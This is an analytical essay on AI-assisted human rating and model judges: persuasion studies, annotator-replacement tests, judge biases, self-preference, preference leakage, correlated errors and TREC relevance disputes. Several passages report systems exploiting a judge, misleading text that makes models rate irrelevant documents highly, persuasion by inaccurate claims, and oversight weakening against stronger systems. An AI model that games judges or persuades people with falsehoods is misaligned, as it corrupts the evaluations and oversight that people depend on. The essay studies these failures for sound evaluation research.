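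The comparison between the human-only and AI-assisted teams remains useful because it shows what can happen when raters are already competent. People who reproduce 94% of results without AI have little room to improve on that task. They had much more room to improve at finding errors, but help with routine coding did not make them better at it. Assistance may even have drawn their attention to the problems ChatGPT could handle and away from those that required understanding the study, though the experiment did not test this explanation.

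### Persuasion by accurate and inaccurate claims

A rater who depends on an assistant also has to reject its answers when they are wrong. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that raters given an answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to it, which would defeat the purpose of involving a person.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured how persuasive current models are. In the first study, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could earn bonuses. The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points compared with a neutral chat, and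 the AI moved them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In a later study, AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to donate real money.

The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it gives. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to the message length and speed of human debaters, it made about 12 and was no more persuasive than debaters who had received extra coaching. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive. The share of inaccurate claims was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with whether people felt their partner had lied or made things up.

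These conversations were about political opinions and charity, and the researchers had instructed the AI to persuade. An assistant that points out bugs has a different task, and raters can sometimes test its claims, but the raters who most need help are the least able to do so. Limiting the length of the assistant's arguments, as Carro and colleagues did with their debaters, might reduce the pressure on the rater. It would weaken correct arguments too, so only an experiment with known answers could show whether ratings become more accurate.

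### When assisted ratings are more valid

Whether assistance makes ratings more accurate depends on how often the assistant is right. Let r be the share of items on which it is right, g the gain in raters' accuracy on those items, and l the loss on the others. Then

overall change = r·g − (1 − r)·l,

which is positive only if r is greater than l/(g + l). Suppose that help adds 15 points when the assistant is right and costs 20 when it is wrong. The assistant then has to be right on more than 57% of the items. Jain and colleagues' fact-checking assistant was right on 87.7% of all sentences, which would give a gain of nearly 11 points, but on only 60.5% of those it was least confident about, where the gain would shrink to about one point. At 50%, raters would do better without it.

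Assistance can therefore make ratings more valid. Jain and colleagues, for example, accepted the AI's verdict on sentences where it was confident and gave the uncertain ones to people, who saw search results and quotations but no verdict. This combination was 91.3% accurate, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone and 89.3% for the same combination when the people had no help. The figures may be slightly optimistic, because the researchers chose the confidence threshold on the same sentences used to measure accuracy. Even so, the case against the purely human score is strong here, because majority votes by unassisted people were correct on only 80.6% of the sentences.

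Jain and colleagues could show this only because they had an answer key. To support such a claim, a key must be independent of the raters, the assistant and the systems under test. Experts with unlimited time can provide one, unless they consulted the same assistant. Program tests are more objective but miss faults they weren't written to find. Planted errors are known with certainty but may be easier to spot than natural ones. Errors found in advance, like those Brodeur and colleagues used, are realistic, but the list is probably incomplete.

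The evaluator also has to check the accuracy of ratings separately for each system, because an assistant that misses one system's mistakes more often than another's can distort the ranking even if it makes ratings more accurate on average.

Without an answer key, an assisted score measures how often people accept a system's work after seeing a particular assistant's advice. That may still be useful if real users will have the same assistant, but it does not measure correctness. To test how heavily the score depends on the choice of assistant, an evaluator can repeat some of the ratings with an assistant from another developer, or with one that argues for the opposite verdict. If the ratings stay the same, the work may be sound, or the assistants may share a blind spot, which is plausible because AI reviews closely resemble one another.

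Evaluators can also test a method on tasks with known answers, but the results are likely to overstate its accuracy on harder tasks that people can't check. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a 2025 study of four games, including debate and a search for hidden flaws in code, in which every form of oversight succeeded less often as the system under scrutiny became stronger.

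## Testing whether a model can replace human raters

A model judge gives the final rating, which an AI assistant would leave to a person. Model judges are attractive mainly because they cost less than human raters. GDPval's comparisons take roughly 2,000 hours of expert time for each model tested. Before using a model judge, evaluators need evidence that its ratings support the same conclusions as human ratings.

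### How a model judge works

The prompt for a model judge contains the original request, one or more answers to it, instructions for rating and a list of permitted verdicts. In *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) reused the human raters' instructions where these were available, and told the model to answer with one of the permitted verdicts and no explanation. Some models refused to judge sensitive items or wrote an explanation without a verdict. The researchers replaced those responses with random verdicts, which lowered the measured agreement with people for models that often refused.

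A model judge can score each answer separately or choose between two. When it scores them separately, it usually follows a rubric. In HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical conversations, physicians write the criteria and a model checks each answer against them. Pairwise choice avoids the problem of a judge scoring more generously than people do, but the order of the two answers can influence the verdict. Some evaluators judge each item with several models or prompts and take the majority verdict. The evaluator then averages the scores, counts wins or fits a ranking model like Arena's.

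Model judges became common after Zheng and colleagues published MT-Bench in 2023. In MT-Bench, people and models compare pairs of chatbot replies to a set of open-ended questions. Zheng and colleagues reported that GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) trace the use of model judges to MT-Bench and follow its convention of leaving out comparisons that people called a tie.

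The 80% is raw agreement on one kind of task, without correction for chance. It doesn't show whether the preferred replies were correct, or how well the same judge would rate medical safety or slide design. It also comes with no rule for deciding whether 80% is enough, and even a competent person wouldn't match other people's verdicts every time.

### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose such a rule. They compare the model with each human rater in turn and ask which of the two comes closer to everyone else's labels. The test needs at least three people and, in most cases, 50 to 100 labelled items. It has five steps:

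1. Leave out one rater, j. For each item, calculate what share of the remaining raters chose the same label as the model, and what share chose the same label as rater j.
2. Give the model a point if its share is at least as high as rater j's, and give rater j a point if theirs is at least as high as the model's. If the shares are equal, both get a point. Dividing the points by the number of items gives ρ(model) and ρ(j).
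3. Allow for the model's lower cost with a margin, ε. The model beats rater j if a significance test supports ρ(model) > ρ(j) − ε.
4. Repeat this for every rater, with a statistical correction for running several tests.
5. Calculate the winning rate, ω, which is the share of raters the model beats. The model passes if ω is at least 0.5.

Items on which both get a point cancel out, so the third step comes down to whether

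(items where rater j is closer − items where the model is closer) / all items

is reliably below ε. For numerical ratings, the test uses the distance between scores instead of the share of matching labels.

In an invented example, three crowd workers and a model each mark 100 answers as pass or fail. The workers all agree on 70 answers, and the model's mark differs from theirs on 8 of these. On the other 30, one worker disagrees with the other two, and the model's mark matches the majority on 22. Among those 22, worker 1 is in the minority on 12, worker 2 on 8 and worker 3 on 2.

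With worker 1 left out, the model is closer to the remaining two workers on the 12 answers where only worker 1 disagreed. Worker 1 is closer to them on the 8 answers where only the model disagreed, and the two are equally close on the other 80. The table gives the results for all three workers at ε = 0.1.

| Worker left out | Model closer | Worker closer | Difference | p-value | Model beats worker? |
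|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 8 | −0.04 | 0.001 | Yes |
| 2 | 8 | 8 | 0.00 | 0.007 | Yes |
| 3 | 2 | 8 | 0.06 | 0.10 | No |

The first two results remain significant after the correction for multiple tests, so the winning rate is 2/3. The model passes, although the most careful worker was closer to the others than the model was.

The outcome here depends on the margin, ε. The model would beat none of the three workers with ε = 0 and all three with ε = 0.2. Calderon and colleagues use 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled raters and 0.2 for experts, because experts cost more. That makes sense for saving money, but it makes the test most lenient where human judgement is most valuable. An evaluator who cares more about accuracy than savings should choose a smaller margin and label more items.

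The test also assumes that the raters worked without AI. Suppose workers 1 and 2 had copied the model's verdicts on the 8 answers where it contradicted all three workers. Only 16 of the 300 human labels would change, but worker 3, who rated without AI, would now be the only one to disagree on those answers, and the model would beat all three workers even with no margin. A few copied ratings can therefore produce evidence for replacing the raters.

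### Results on ten datasets

Calderon and colleagues ran the test on ten existing datasets with six models from 2024: two versions each of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, plus Llama 3.1 and Mistral v3. Llama and Mistral couldn't process images, so only the other four models were tested on the two image tasks. The table shows how many models passed when the prompt contained instructions but no examples.

| Dataset | Task | Raters | Models that passed |
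|---|---|---|---|
| CEBaB-S | Star rating of restaurant reviews | Crowd workers | 6 of 6 |
| CEBaB-A | Sentiment about aspects of a restaurant | Crowd workers | 5 of 6 |
| Framing | Yes/no questions on climate articles | Skilled | 5 of 6 |
| Lesion | Features of skin lesions in images | Skilled | 2 of 4 |
| WAX | Relationship between two words | Crowd workers | 2 of 6 |
| 10k Prompts | Quality of prompts | Skilled | 2 of 6 |
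| LGBTeen | Emotional support for queer teenagers | Experts | 2 of 6 |
| KiloGram | Descriptions of abstract shapes | Crowd workers | 1 of 4 |
| SummEval | Quality of summaries | Experts | 0 of 6 |
| MT-Bench | Comparison of chatbot conversations | Experts | 0 of 6 |

Two models passed on SummEval when the prompt included four examples with human ratings, so at least one model passed on nine of the ten datasets. This count makes the results look better than they are, because an evaluator normally picks one model as the judge, and a model picked at random would have failed more often than it passed.

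The exception was MT-Bench, the dataset that made model judges popular. This doesn't prove that GPT-4o judged it badly. On average, only about two of the three experts had labelled each conversation pair, so there was usually only one person to compare the model with. The experts also agreed with each other only 66% of the time, and when raters disagree this much, the test can rarely show whether the model or the human rater is better.

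Results also differed within datasets. All the models passed the test when rating the colours of skin lesions but did poorly on asymmetry and irregular borders. Gemini 1.5 Pro beat all six raters overall, so a hospital that looked only at that result could easily have missed these weaknesses.

A pass means the model is about as good as one more rater of the same kind. Many benchmarks use the majority vote of several raters, which is a higher standard. If three raters are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, their majority is right about 90% of the time. A model that is right 80% of the time matches any one of them but is worse than the panel. Running the model three times and taking its majority answer won't help much, because it will tend to repeat its mistakes.

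### A newer test with current models

The original test requires the same raters to label every item, but on crowd platforms each worker often rates only a few. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the model's label, and compares chance-corrected agreement before and after the replacement. It repeats this on random resamples of the items. The model passes if the drop in agreement is reliably less than a tenth of the human raters' disagreement. If human agreement is 0.60, for example, the drop must be less than 0.1 × (1 − 0.60) = 0.04.

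Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With the default prompt, models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset (35%). With whichever prompt suited each model best, this rose to 95 (47%). Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of its 20 datasets with at least one prompt, while GPT-5.6 Terra passed on 8 of 17. The results that allow a choice of prompt are somewhat inflated, since trying several prompts gives a model more chances to pass by luck.

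Whether a model passed depended more on the task than on the model. With the default prompt, every model passed on restaurant reviews, and none passed on hate speech, persuasion or loneliness. On the loneliness dataset, agreement among three human labels was 0.90, but it fell to between 0.18 and 0.61 when a model's label replaced one of them. The test is therefore still necessary, even with better models.

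Omar and colleagues used one dataset, a set of small photographs with an independent answer key, to check whether models that passed the test were also accurate. Individual people were 94% accurate on these photographs. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least this accurate passed, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. This strongly supports the test for tasks with a correct answer, but it can't show that a pass means the same thing for tasks that ask for a preference.

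Human agreement was also lowest for preferences. It was below 0.2 on most of the datasets in which people chose between generated outputs, and at that level a pass may mean little. If a judge that answers at random replaces one of three human raters, only one of the three pairs of labels still comes from two humans, so agreement falls by about two thirds. When human agreement is 0.60, that loss is 0.40 and the judge fails. When it is 0.05, the loss is about 0.03, well within the allowed 0.095, and the judge can pass. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when human agreement is at least 0.2.

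Even with high agreement, a model can pass by following the majority. Omar and colleagues simulated two groups of raters with different views, and a model that adopted the larger group's view usually passed. An evaluator who wants to represent both groups has to test the model against each separately. Neither version of the test can detect a bias that the people and the model share, and neither checks whether the model's errors favour one of the systems it is judging, which matters most for a ranking.

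### Agreement by task and by type of rater

Bavaresco and colleagues compiled JUDGE-BENCH, 20 datasets with more than 70,000 human-rated items, and tested 11 models on it to see more broadly where model judges match people. They measured agreement with people using Cohen's kappa for labels and rank correlation for scores on a scale, where a correlation of 1 would mean the same order. Where the data allowed, they also estimated how well a single rater matched the combined human ratings. The table shows some results for GPT-4o, the best model on average.

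| Dataset | Measure | GPT-4o | Single rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar, natural (instruction following) | Kappa | 0.84 | – |
| LLMBar, adversarial | Kappa | 0.58 | – |
| QAGS (consistency of summaries) | Kappa | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Topical Chat (dialogue) | Kappa | 0.05 | 0.58 |
| Medical safety | Kappa | 0.01 | – |
| DICES-990 (chatbot safety) | Kappa | −0.24 | 0.27 |
| Recipe generation | Correlation | 0.78 | 0.65 |
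| English–German translation, 2020 | Correlation | 0.63 | 0.81 |

GPT-4o's agreement with human raters averaged a kappa of 0.28, but almost none of the tasks had a kappa near that average. On recipes, GPT-4o matched people's combined ratings better than a single person did. On dialogue, its agreement with people was close to chance. People agreed with each other reasonably well on dialogue, so difficult items can't explain the failure.

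Results were worst on safety labels. The six models that gave the most usable answers all had negative kappas on DICES-990. Bavaresco and colleagues partly blame safety training, which makes the models refuse or explain instead of giving a verdict. But replacing refusals with random verdicts pushes kappa towards zero, not below it, so the verdicts the models did give must have disagreed with the raters' more often than chance would predict. A newer model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, also had trouble with this kind of data. When Omar and colleagues used its label to replace one of three human labels on a smaller DICES set, agreement fell from 0.20 to 0.14.

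On the datasets that used scales, all 11 models correlated better with non-experts than with experts. Bavaresco and colleagues suggest that non-experts, like models, may rely on surface features, while experts apply stricter criteria, though they call this speculative. Differences between the tasks may also contribute, because experts and non-experts mostly rated different datasets. Where both groups rated the same DICES conversations, GPT-4o's kappa was nearly the same with experts (−0.20) as with crowd workers (−0.22). Still, a good result with crowd workers doesn't justify replacing specialists.

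The models also matched human raters better on human-written texts than on machine-generated ones. The datasets again differed between the two groups, but the result is a concern for benchmarks, which mostly need judgements of machine output. The collection mainly covers English, and the models may have seen some of the public datasets during training, in which case they would match people less well on new items.

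### Chance, consistency and bias in 21 judges

Norman and colleagues ran the largest of these studies in March and April 2026, with 21 judges from nine providers making about 541,000 judgements. They used three benchmarks. MT-Bench contains preferences, JudgeBench (a separate test from JUDGE-BENCH) contains answers that are objectively correct or incorrect, and RewardBench contains pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

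| Benchmark | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 79–85% | 0.38–0.51 | 39 points |
| JudgeBench | 65–96% | 0.27–0.88 | 24 points |
| RewardBench | 83–96% | 0.62–0.90 | 10 points |

Norman and colleagues conclude that raw agreement greatly overstates how well judges distinguish good answers from bad ones. They write that a judge with 85% agreement on MT-Bench has a kappa of only about 0.48, because chance agreement is about one third. But the kappa formula gives a different result:

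(0.85 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) ≈ 0.78.

Correcting for chance therefore explains only about 7 of the 37 points. Most of the rest probably comes from ties, because the raw figure excludes comparisons that people called a tie, while kappa seems to include them. If chance agreement is one third, a kappa of 0.48 corresponds to about 65% agreement across all comparisons. The judges apparently matched people's clear preferences well but were poor at recognising ties.

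A kappa of 0.48 is also less alarming when compared with agreement between human raters. In the MT-Bench data that Calderon and colleagues used, which included ties as a third option, experts agreed with each other 66% of the time, with a kappa of 0.49. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different parts of the data, but it suggests that the best model judges are near the level of an individual expert. Given the large gap, evaluators should correct for chance and report how they count ties.

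A judge's rank on one benchmark was a poor guide to its rank on another. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench, with a kappa of 0.47, and twentieth on JudgeBench, with a kappa of 0.28. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 stayed in the top four on all three benchmarks. Some of the differences in rank mean little, since adjacent judges on MT-Bench differed by less than 0.01 on average. But the drop in Llama's kappa is real, and it shows that a judge can predict people's preferences reasonably well and still be bad at recognising correct answers.

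Norman and colleagues measured consistency by giving 17 of the judges the same items three to five times, with the models' randomness setting at zero. The judges nearly always repeated their verdicts. Average reliability was 0.94 on MT-Bench and 0.91 on JudgeBench, where 1 means identical verdicts every time. Consistency is much easier for a model than for a person, and it is weak evidence of quality because a judge that always chose the first answer would also score 1.

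Position bias is a judge's tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. If two systems are equally good and the judge picks the first answer 60% of the time, the system that always comes first will appear to lead by 20 points. Showing the judge every pair in both orders gives each system 50%. This doubles the number of judgements and doesn't make the judge better at telling answers apart, but its errors no longer favour one system.

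Norman and colleagues had models compare answers in both orders and measured position bias as how far the first answer's win rate was from 50%. Gemini 2.5 Pro had almost no position bias, at 0.2 percentage points. Qwen 3 8B was the most consistent judge in the study, with a reliability of 0.99, but its bias was 19 points. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the same reliability and a bias of 12.5 points. Norman and colleagues call this combination of high consistency and strong bias the consistency–bias paradox.

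However, the 19 points may exaggerate the bias. In the consistency runs, reversing the order changed Qwen's verdict on 18.9% of MT-Bench items. Even if every change favoured the same position, that position's share of wins would move only about 9.5 points from 50%. Ties could explain some of the difference, because if a judge often declares ties, the first answer wins less than half the time even when the judge favours neither position. The share of changed verdicts is easier to interpret, and its median rose from 9% on MT-Bench to 17% on JudgeBench, so order mattered more when the items were harder.

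Length bias, or verbosity bias, is a preference for longer answers regardless of their content. Norman and colleagues measured the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict on MT-Bench, and it was below 0.011 for all 21 judges. Studies from 2023 found much larger effects, they note, but they warn that they used a single prompt and a single measure. The correlation also can't separate the effect of length from that of quality. A fair judge would favour longer answers if they were more complete, so a correlation near zero could conceal a bias in either direction. A more direct check would be to pad an answer without adding content and see whether the verdict changes.

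Norman and colleagues switched off or limited reasoning in models that normally reason before answering, so the results apply to judges that mostly answered directly. The same models might do better, or at least differently, with reasoning enabled.

### GDPval's automated grader

GDPval began with expert comparisons, and OpenAI then released an automated grader for the benchmark's 220 public tasks. The grader uses GPT-5 with high reasoning effort and compares pairs of deliverables, as the experts did. Patwardhan and colleagues report that the grader agreed with experts 65.7% of the time, while experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time.

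These percentages give partial credit, so they aren't raw agreement in the usual sense. An expert's verdict, H, and the grader's verdict, A, each take the value 1 if the model's deliverable is better, 0 if the human professional's is better and 0.5 for a tie. Agreement is the average of

1 − |H − A|,

so a tie against a win counts as half an agreement.

Flipping a coin to choose between two equally good deliverables would produce 50% agreement. The experts exceeded that by about 21 points and the grader by about 16, so the grader trailed by only five points but had about three quarters of the experts' margin over chance. That fraction is smaller if chance agreement is higher, as it is for weak models, which lose most of their comparisons. Patwardhan and colleagues found the highest agreement on the less capable models, whose work was easier to tell apart from a professional's.

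The GPT-5-based grader agreed less with human raters on work by capable OpenAI models. Patwardhan and colleagues connect this to evidence that models favour their own answers. The weakness is especially inconvenient because the grader's developers most want to evaluate OpenAI's newest models.

Patwardhan and colleagues also excluded 12 of the 220 tasks that the grader couldn't handle, including some that required internet access and three software tasks that needed languages other than Python. The grader handles sounds other than speech poorly, and missing fonts can change how it renders a document. The 65.7% omits the excluded tasks and any comparison on which the software failed, so it describes the grader under favourable conditions.

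OpenAI still recommends expert comparison and doesn't consider the grader a full substitute. A later GDPval score from this grader is therefore a prediction of how experts would vote, and belongs in a separate column from the 47.6% that experts gave Claude Opus 4.1. A different model judge would need its own comparison with experts, because the 65.7% agreement with experts was measured only for this grader.

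The accuracy of such a prediction depends on whether the grader's errors mostly favour one side. Suppose the grader and an expert give opposite verdicts on 34% of comparisons. If half of these errors favour the model being tested, they cancel out and its score is correct. If 60% favour the model, its score is almost 7 points too high (0.34 × (0.60 − 0.40) = 0.068). That is more than the five points GPT-5 gained when Patwardhan and colleagues improved its prompt and tools.

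Part of that improvement involved having GPT-5 produce four attempts at each task and a GPT-5 judge choose the best one. The human experts then compared that attempt with the professional's work, so the five-point gain reflects their preferences. If the automated grader had measured the gain instead, one GPT-5 judge would have been grading work that another had selected, and some of the gain might have come from preferences the two judges shared.

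## Errors that a model judge shares with the systems it grades

Any model judge may come from the same developer as a system it grades, or that system may have been trained on the judge's outputs. In an extreme case, a GPT-5 judge scores work that another instance of GPT-5 selected. The judge's mistakes can then depend on which system wrote an answer, and you can't tell this from its average agreement with people.

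Suppose people compare systems A and B on 1,000 prompts and prefer A's answer 520 times. A model judge agrees with them on 900 of the comparisons, which gives a kappa of 0.80, far above the 0.38–0.51 that Norman and colleagues measured on MT-Bench. In 70 of the 100 disagreements, people choose A and the judge chooses B. In the other 30, people choose B and the judge chooses A. The judge therefore prefers A 520 − 70 + 30 = 480 times, so B leads by 40 when A should lead by 40.

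Let L be A's lead among people in percentage points, d the percentage of comparisons on which the judge disagrees with them, and s the share of those disagreements that favour B. Then

measured lead = L − 2d·(2s − 1).

The table shows how lopsided the errors have to be to erase A's lead if the judge agrees with people 90% of the time.

| A's lead among people | Share of the judge's errors favouring B that erases it |
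|---|---|
| 2 points (51–49) | 55% |
| 4 points (52–48) | 60% |
| 10 points (55–45) | 75% |
| 20 points (60–40) | 100% |

If a model judge agrees with human raters on 90% of comparisons, its bias cannot reverse a lead of more than 20 points, but even a slight bias can reverse a lead of two. The 20-point limit applies only if agreement is also 90% on the two systems being compared. Average agreement over many easy pairs can be 90% even when agreement on the top two systems is much lower.

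### Preference for its own outputs

Self-preference is a model judge's tendency to score its own outputs, or those of related models, higher than people do. A judge that often picks its own answers isn't necessarily biased. If it picks its own answer in 70% of comparisons and people pick the judge's answer in 65%, the bias is only 5 percentage points.

*UDA* (2025) compared the scores that large models gave their own answers with the scores that other judges gave the same answers. The difference ranged from −38% to +90% on Arena Hard, a set of difficult chatbot prompts, and from −21% to +56% on the researchers' own dataset. Some judges underrate themselves, so an evaluator can't correct for this bias by deducting a fixed amount from every judge's score for itself. The other judges were also models, so the comparison would miss any preference that all the judges share.

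Hiding the systems' names is a weaker safeguard with model judges than with people. *UDA* reports that large models tend to favour their own answers when these are anonymous, and do so less when they see the real names, while smaller models do so more. Earlier research has linked self-preference to a model's ability to recognise its own writing, and a judge may also favour phrasing it would have been likely to produce itself. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore looks at response style as a way to reduce the bias, along with the data developers use to tune a model after its initial training.

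### Preference for models trained on its data

Developers often train a new model, the student, on text written by a stronger one, because this is cheaper than hiring people to write examples. The student can pick up the stronger model's phrasing, layout and habits. If the stronger model later serves as the judge, it may score the student higher for resembling it. This bias is called *preference leakage*.

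*Preference Leakage* (2025) found that each judge was clearly biased towards its own student models. The bias was greater for smaller students and for some types of question. It was especially hard to detect on subjective questions, which is a problem for human-judgement benchmarks because they mostly ask questions of that kind.

Preference leakage can occur even when the judge and the tested system come from different companies, because one company may have trained its model on another's outputs. To rule this out, an evaluator would need to know where each system's training data came from, and developers often don't publish this. Text from popular chatbots is also common on the web, so many developers may have unintentionally trained their systems partly on output from the same few models.

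### Mistakes common to many models

A judge and a system can also make the same mistake without either having learned from the other. Suppose systems A and B each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly, and the judge has the wrong answer to 12 of the 100. On those 12, A gives the judge's wrong answer 10 times and the right answer twice, while B gives the judge's wrong answer twice and the right answer 10 times. The judge passes 10 of A's mistakes and fails 2 of its correct answers, so A scores 80 + 10 − 2 = 88. B scores 80 + 2 − 10 = 72.

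Systems A and B are equally good, but the judge scores them 16 points apart because its errors on A differ in direction from its errors on B. It made 12 errors on each system, so even an evaluator who measured its accuracy separately for A and B would find 88% both times.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) tested whether judges favour systems that resemble them. It measured similarity by how much two models' answers overlap, including their mistakes, beyond what their accuracy alone would produce. Judges' scores correlated with this similarity at 0.84 on average. Some of that correlation reflects better answers, because a capable judge tends to resemble accurate systems. But it remained statistically significant for every judge after the researchers controlled for accuracy, and it wasn't limited to models from the judge's own family. Part of the remaining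 correlation could also reflect better answers, since a single accuracy figure may not capture everything that makes one system's answers better.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both get wrong. With three wrong options, two models choosing among them at random would match a third of the time. The study found substantially more overlap between models that share a developer or a base architecture, and between models that are individually accurate. More capable judges will make fewer mistakes, but their remaining mistakes may increasingly be the same ones that capable systems make. Some of the overlap may occur simply because certain wrong answers are closer to the truth, so any good model could choose them.

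The most recent evidence comes from *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), which compared language models with decision models, a cheaper and faster alternative for grading work against a rubric. The two kinds of judge agreed with each other more than with the human labels. The language models also repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, even when they reasoned at length. A second decision model, from another vendor, showed a similar pattern. The judges tended to give lower marks than people did. They may have read the rubric too literally or avoided awarding the top level, but the data could not distinguish between these explanations. Two decision models are too few to represent the whole class.

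### Wrong answers that judges pass

On other tasks, model judges are too lenient. In *Beyond Consensus*, a study led from the National University of Singapore, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models write feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students. All 14 models then judged whether each piece of feedback was valid. Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models, which took more than 200 hours.

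Most judges recognised over 96% of the valid feedback but typically caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Raw agreement hides this weakness because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. A judge with exactly those rates would agree with the experts on about 91% of items, while a judge that accepted everything would agree on about 92.5%.

A lenient judge also makes systems look more alike. The experts found 86.5% of GPT-4's feedback valid and 95.4% of Claude 3 Opus's. The same hypothetical judge would score them at 93.2% and 95.0%, shrinking the gap from nearly nine points to less than two.

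The judges were sometimes too strict, however. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 53.5% of the invalid feedback but accepted only 83.8% of the valid feedback. The largest error by a single judge was also too strict, an estimate of 75.2% for Qwen Coder Plus when the true figure was 92.8%.

Jain, Ahmed and colleagues corrected these scores with the pass-rate formula from the discussion of rater errors, h·q + f·(1 − q), where q is the share of a system's answers that are valid, and h and f are the shares of valid and invalid answers that the judge passes. They fitted it to all 196 judge-system pairs at once, using the expert labels to anchor the estimates. Without expert labels, the estimates of q were off by up to 15.8 points. With labels for five systems, the average error on the sixth was 1.2 points.

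The method assumes that a judge's h and f are the same for every system, which the researchers acknowledge is a strong assumption. Self-preference, preference leakage and shared mistakes all violate it. A correction based on older systems could therefore fail on a new one that resembles the judge more closely. (Other statistical corrections use human ratings of the new system itself.)

### The dispute over relevance judgements

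Researchers in information retrieval, the field behind search engines, have argued about model judges in unusually concrete terms. Many of their shared tests come from TREC, the Text REtrieval Conference organised by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Each team submits a run, its system's ranked list of documents or passages for every query. NIST pools the top results from all the runs, human assessors grade these results for relevance, and the grades determine each run's score. *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (2023) describes the human grading as slow and costly, and discusses various ways to divide the work between people and models.

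*A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (2024) compared four ways of grading passages for relevance in the TREC 2024 track on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system finds passages and writes an answer from them. In the first, NIST assessors graded the passages as usual. In the second, they graded a smaller, filtered pool without seeing any model's grades. In the third, they edited grades from UMBRELA, a tool that has a language model grade each passage. The assessors received these passages in groups, with a note saying, for example, that the model had found them highly relevant. The fourth used UMBRELA's grades unchanged.

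The study concluded that UMBRELA's grades could replace fully manual ones for measuring how well whole runs perform. UMBRELA also graded every query, which the human assessors had no time to do. The operator of a major commercial search engine reported that its model's labels were more accurate than those of any outside labeller. *LLMs as Assessors* (2026) cites a study in which model grades correlated strongly with those of trained assessors and were generally better than crowd workers'.

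Clarke and Dietz's *LLM-based relevance assessment still can't replace human relevance assessment* (2024) argues that a model judge is in effect another search system. A judge estimates how relevant a passage is to a query, and many search systems do the same in their last step to rank results. A team can therefore build the judge into its system. One team at TREC 2024, WaterlooClarke, deliberately did so by using model-made relevance judgements as its final ranking step.

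Suppose that human assessors consider ten documents relevant to a query. A model judge recognises eight of them and wrongly marks two others as relevant. A system built on the judge returns the judge's ten documents and scores 100%, although people would give it 80%. A better system returns the ten documents that people consider relevant, and the judge gives it 80%. The benchmark therefore can't measure performance beyond the judge's own, because a system that surpasses the judge loses points where the two disagree.

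Soboroff's *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (2024) allows an exception when the judge has information that the systems it measures lack, such as human relevance judgements for the test queries. The judge can then be "something more than just another system".

The two sides are partly answering different questions. A model judge can rank existing runs correctly if few of them rely on it, but its accuracy on those runs does not show how it would rank systems built to score well with it. People outside the competition can exploit a judge too. *LLMs as Assessors* also cites research in which misleading text caused models to grade irrelevant documents as perfectly relevant.

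Results from TREC 2025 seem to weaken the case for replacing human assessors. The *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (2026) reports that five groups submitted 36 sets of automatic relevance grades, and that the best sets reached an agreement of only 0.30–0.34 with human assessors. That year's queries were long and often had several parts, which probably made grading harder. Runs could still be ranked correctly despite low agreement on passages, but with this many errors, even a modest bias towards some runs would matter.

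Another TREC 2025 track, on predicting which language models can answer a question, used a model judge anyway. The *Overview of the TREC 2025 Million Large Language Models track* (2026) explains that the organisers had planned for NIST assessors to label the models' answers. Instead, NIST supplied reference answers for 37 of the 50 questions, and GPT-5 compared each model's response with them. This comes closer to Soboroff's exception, since the reference answers give GPT-5 information that the tested models don't have. GPT-5 could still be lenient about what counts as a match. The assessors who wrote the questions also had access to answers from three models, including GPT-5-nano, so models may have influenced the test before grading began.

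### Anthropic's self-rated index

In September 2026, Anthropic published an R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of the company's AI research and development is done by AI. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the index as a way to inform the public. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, so the raters belonged to the same family as the systems whose work they assessed.

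Anthropic rates AI involvement in its R&D work on a scale from AL0, where AI isn't involved, to AL5, where it works fully autonomously, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt under human oversight. Claude reached AL4 on 26% of the measured work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to evaluate AI work carries a risk.

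If the same model rated both months, general leniency would not explain the rise to 26%. In that case, the model can't have mislabelled more than about 1% of the other work as AL4 in February, or the reported share for that month would have been higher. But by August, much more of the work may have been just below AL4, where a lenient model is more likely to overrate it. If a newer model did the August ratings, it may also have applied the scale differently.

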